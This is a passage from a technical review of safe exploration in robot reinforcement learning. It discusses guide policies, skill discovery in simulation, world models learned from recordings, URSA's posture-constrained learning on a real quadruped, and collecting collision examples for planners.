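How the guide explores also affects how quickly and safely the student learns. Yang and Spaan compared three guides on two Safety Gym tasks. A very cautious guide kept the student safe, but the student did worse than an agent that learned from scratch. A guide that had explored without a limit helped the student earn reward quickly but hardly made it safer. A guide trained with constrained entropy maximisation helped the student learn quickly and stay safe.

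The SaGui results exclude the guide's own training, including its violations. This is reasonable if the guide is trained in a simulator, and one guide can serve many tasks. But the "real world" in these experiments is also a simulation, so they don't test how well a guide trained in a simulator works on a physical robot.

### Learning in simulation or from recordings

The safest option for the robot is to do all its learning in simulation. In *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning*, Cui, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained 100 skills for the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints, in 4,096 parallel simulations. Their method, MOD-Skill, uses DIAYN's reward with three discriminators. One takes the robot's velocities as input, another its tilt and the third the state of its joints, so the skills have to differ in all three respects. With a single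 discriminator that took all of these inputs, most skills were motionless poses, as expected from a mutual-information objective.

The reward also included penalties for collisions, large torques and jerky movements. To prepare the policy for the real robot, Cui and colleagues randomly varied the friction, masses, motor strength and delays in the simulation and pushed the simulated robot at random. They then ran the skills on a real A1 and report that the robot performed them reliably. They don't give the number of trials or falls, so the test is evidence that the transfer can work, but its failure rate is unknown.

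When there is no simulator, there may still be recordings of a machine in use. Kazantzidis and colleagues train a world model on such recordings, which need not contain rewards. A person then drives a simulated car inside the world model for a few minutes and may deliberately leave the road or crash. People compare clips from these imagined drives, and a reward model trained on their comparisons guides a planner that controls the car.

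Training therefore requires no new accidents. However, a world model can't reliably predict kinds of accident that are missing from its recordings, so each kind must usually have happened before. Kazantzidis and colleagues also say that, with earlier methods of this type, an agent in use can still violate safety requirements if the reward model doesn't capture them.

### Learning skills on a real robot

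URSA, the method in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, learns directly on a physical A1. The robot also earns reward for moving forward, so only the way URSA describes its skills is unsupervised. A network compresses the joint angles and body height into two numbers, and a skill is a target for each number's average over time.

For each skill z, URSA maximises the expected return subject to two conditions. The robot's behaviour has to stay close to the target z, and

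C(s, z) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ)] ≤ 0.

In URSA, the user writes the cost c, and a safety critic learns to predict its discounted total, C. In the main experiment, the cost is 0.7 minus a score for how upright the robot is, so a state counts as safe if the score is above 0.7. A separate network sets the penalty weight for each state and skill. When the weight approaches its maximum of 1, the robot ignores both the reward and the target skill and only tries to become safe. URSA also never chooses a target from an unsafe state, so it can't store a skill in which the robot lies on its back.

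The condition still allows the robot to fall, because time spent upright can offset time spent on its back. Suppose the upright score is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on its back. The cost is then −0.3 for standing and 0.7 for lying down. Ignoring discounting, a skill that spends 30% of its time on its back has an average cost of 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0, which satisfies the condition. In a different experiment, the researchers replaced negative costs with 0, which removed this offset. That is the better choice for a designer who wants to prevent falls.

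The real robot trained for five hours, taking 20 actions per second and switching skills every 250 steps. That is at most 360,000 steps, or about 1,440 attempts at a skill. URSA can learn from far fewer steps than COLLIE because it trains the policy mostly on short sequences generated by a world model.

URSA was meant to learn 512 distinct skills. The skills it learned ranged from gaits with the body close to the ground to agile, coordinated walking. In simulation, they covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as the two comparison methods. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs on the real robot, it could try several skills and pick one that still worked. It did better than a single-skill robot in three of five cases.

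The paper shows that a robot can learn varied skills in the real world under a safety constraint. It does not report how many falls or safety violations occurred during the five hours, so we can't tell how much harm the constraint prevented. The constraint also covered only posture, so a person had to bring the robot back when it left its training area.

### Learning about hazards without visiting them

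An agent that learns to recognise hazards from its own experience has to encounter some first. As Kazantzidis and colleagues put it, a self-driving car would have to bump into a post to learn not to bump into it. COLLIE has this problem, because people can label a clip as bad only after the robot has done something bad.

A hand-written rule avoids this problem, as do recordings from another source, such as DoDont's videos of unwanted behaviour. But the agent can't learn which actions lead to hazardous states from a rule that only identifies those states. URSA's cost identifies a fallen robot without any training, yet its safety critic still has to learn which movements end in a fall. To avoid hazardous states while it is still learning, the agent needs a model, a safe starting policy or some practice in a simulator.

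Unsupervised exploration can provide the practice. In the experiments with a point robot and a block, Quessy and colleagues used it to collect unsafe examples on purpose:

1. Train four skills in simulation for 4 million steps, with a reward that combines state marginal matching and DIAYN.
2. Run the skills from the usual starting point and keep the ones that reach the goal. Record 100 episodes with them.
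3. Run the skills from random places all over the floor and record 100 episodes in which the robot hits the block.
4. Use both sets to train a model of the robot's movement, a detector for collisions and an estimate of the region from which the robot can safely reach the goal.
5. Let a planner control the robot, using these models to avoid collisions, and keep updating them.

The random starting points matter because the reward already penalized hitting the block, yet skills that have learned to go around it will still hit it from an unfamiliar position, as all four did. The designer can place the robot anywhere in a simulator, but this would be much harder with a physical robot.

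The planner learned the task more slowly from these examples than from those of a hand-written controller, partly because the skills could reach the goal but not stop there. After 50 more episodes, however, it had mapped a larger safe region. Quessy and colleagues conclude that varied examples make later exploration safer. Their evidence is indirect, since they report task returns and maps of what the robot had learned, but not how often it hit the block.

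Too few examples can also make a robot too cautious. In a version of this task with camera images and a hand-written controller, the robot never reached the goal when it started with fewer than 125 examples. Each failed attempt shrank its estimate of the safe region, until it classified every movement as unsafe and stayed at the start. The researchers solved this by deleting the latest 25 episodes whenever the robot did badly. With that change, 25 starting examples were enough. But the deleted episodes may include collisions, so outside a simulator it would be safer to keep the collision data and delete the episodes only from the data used to estimate the safe region.
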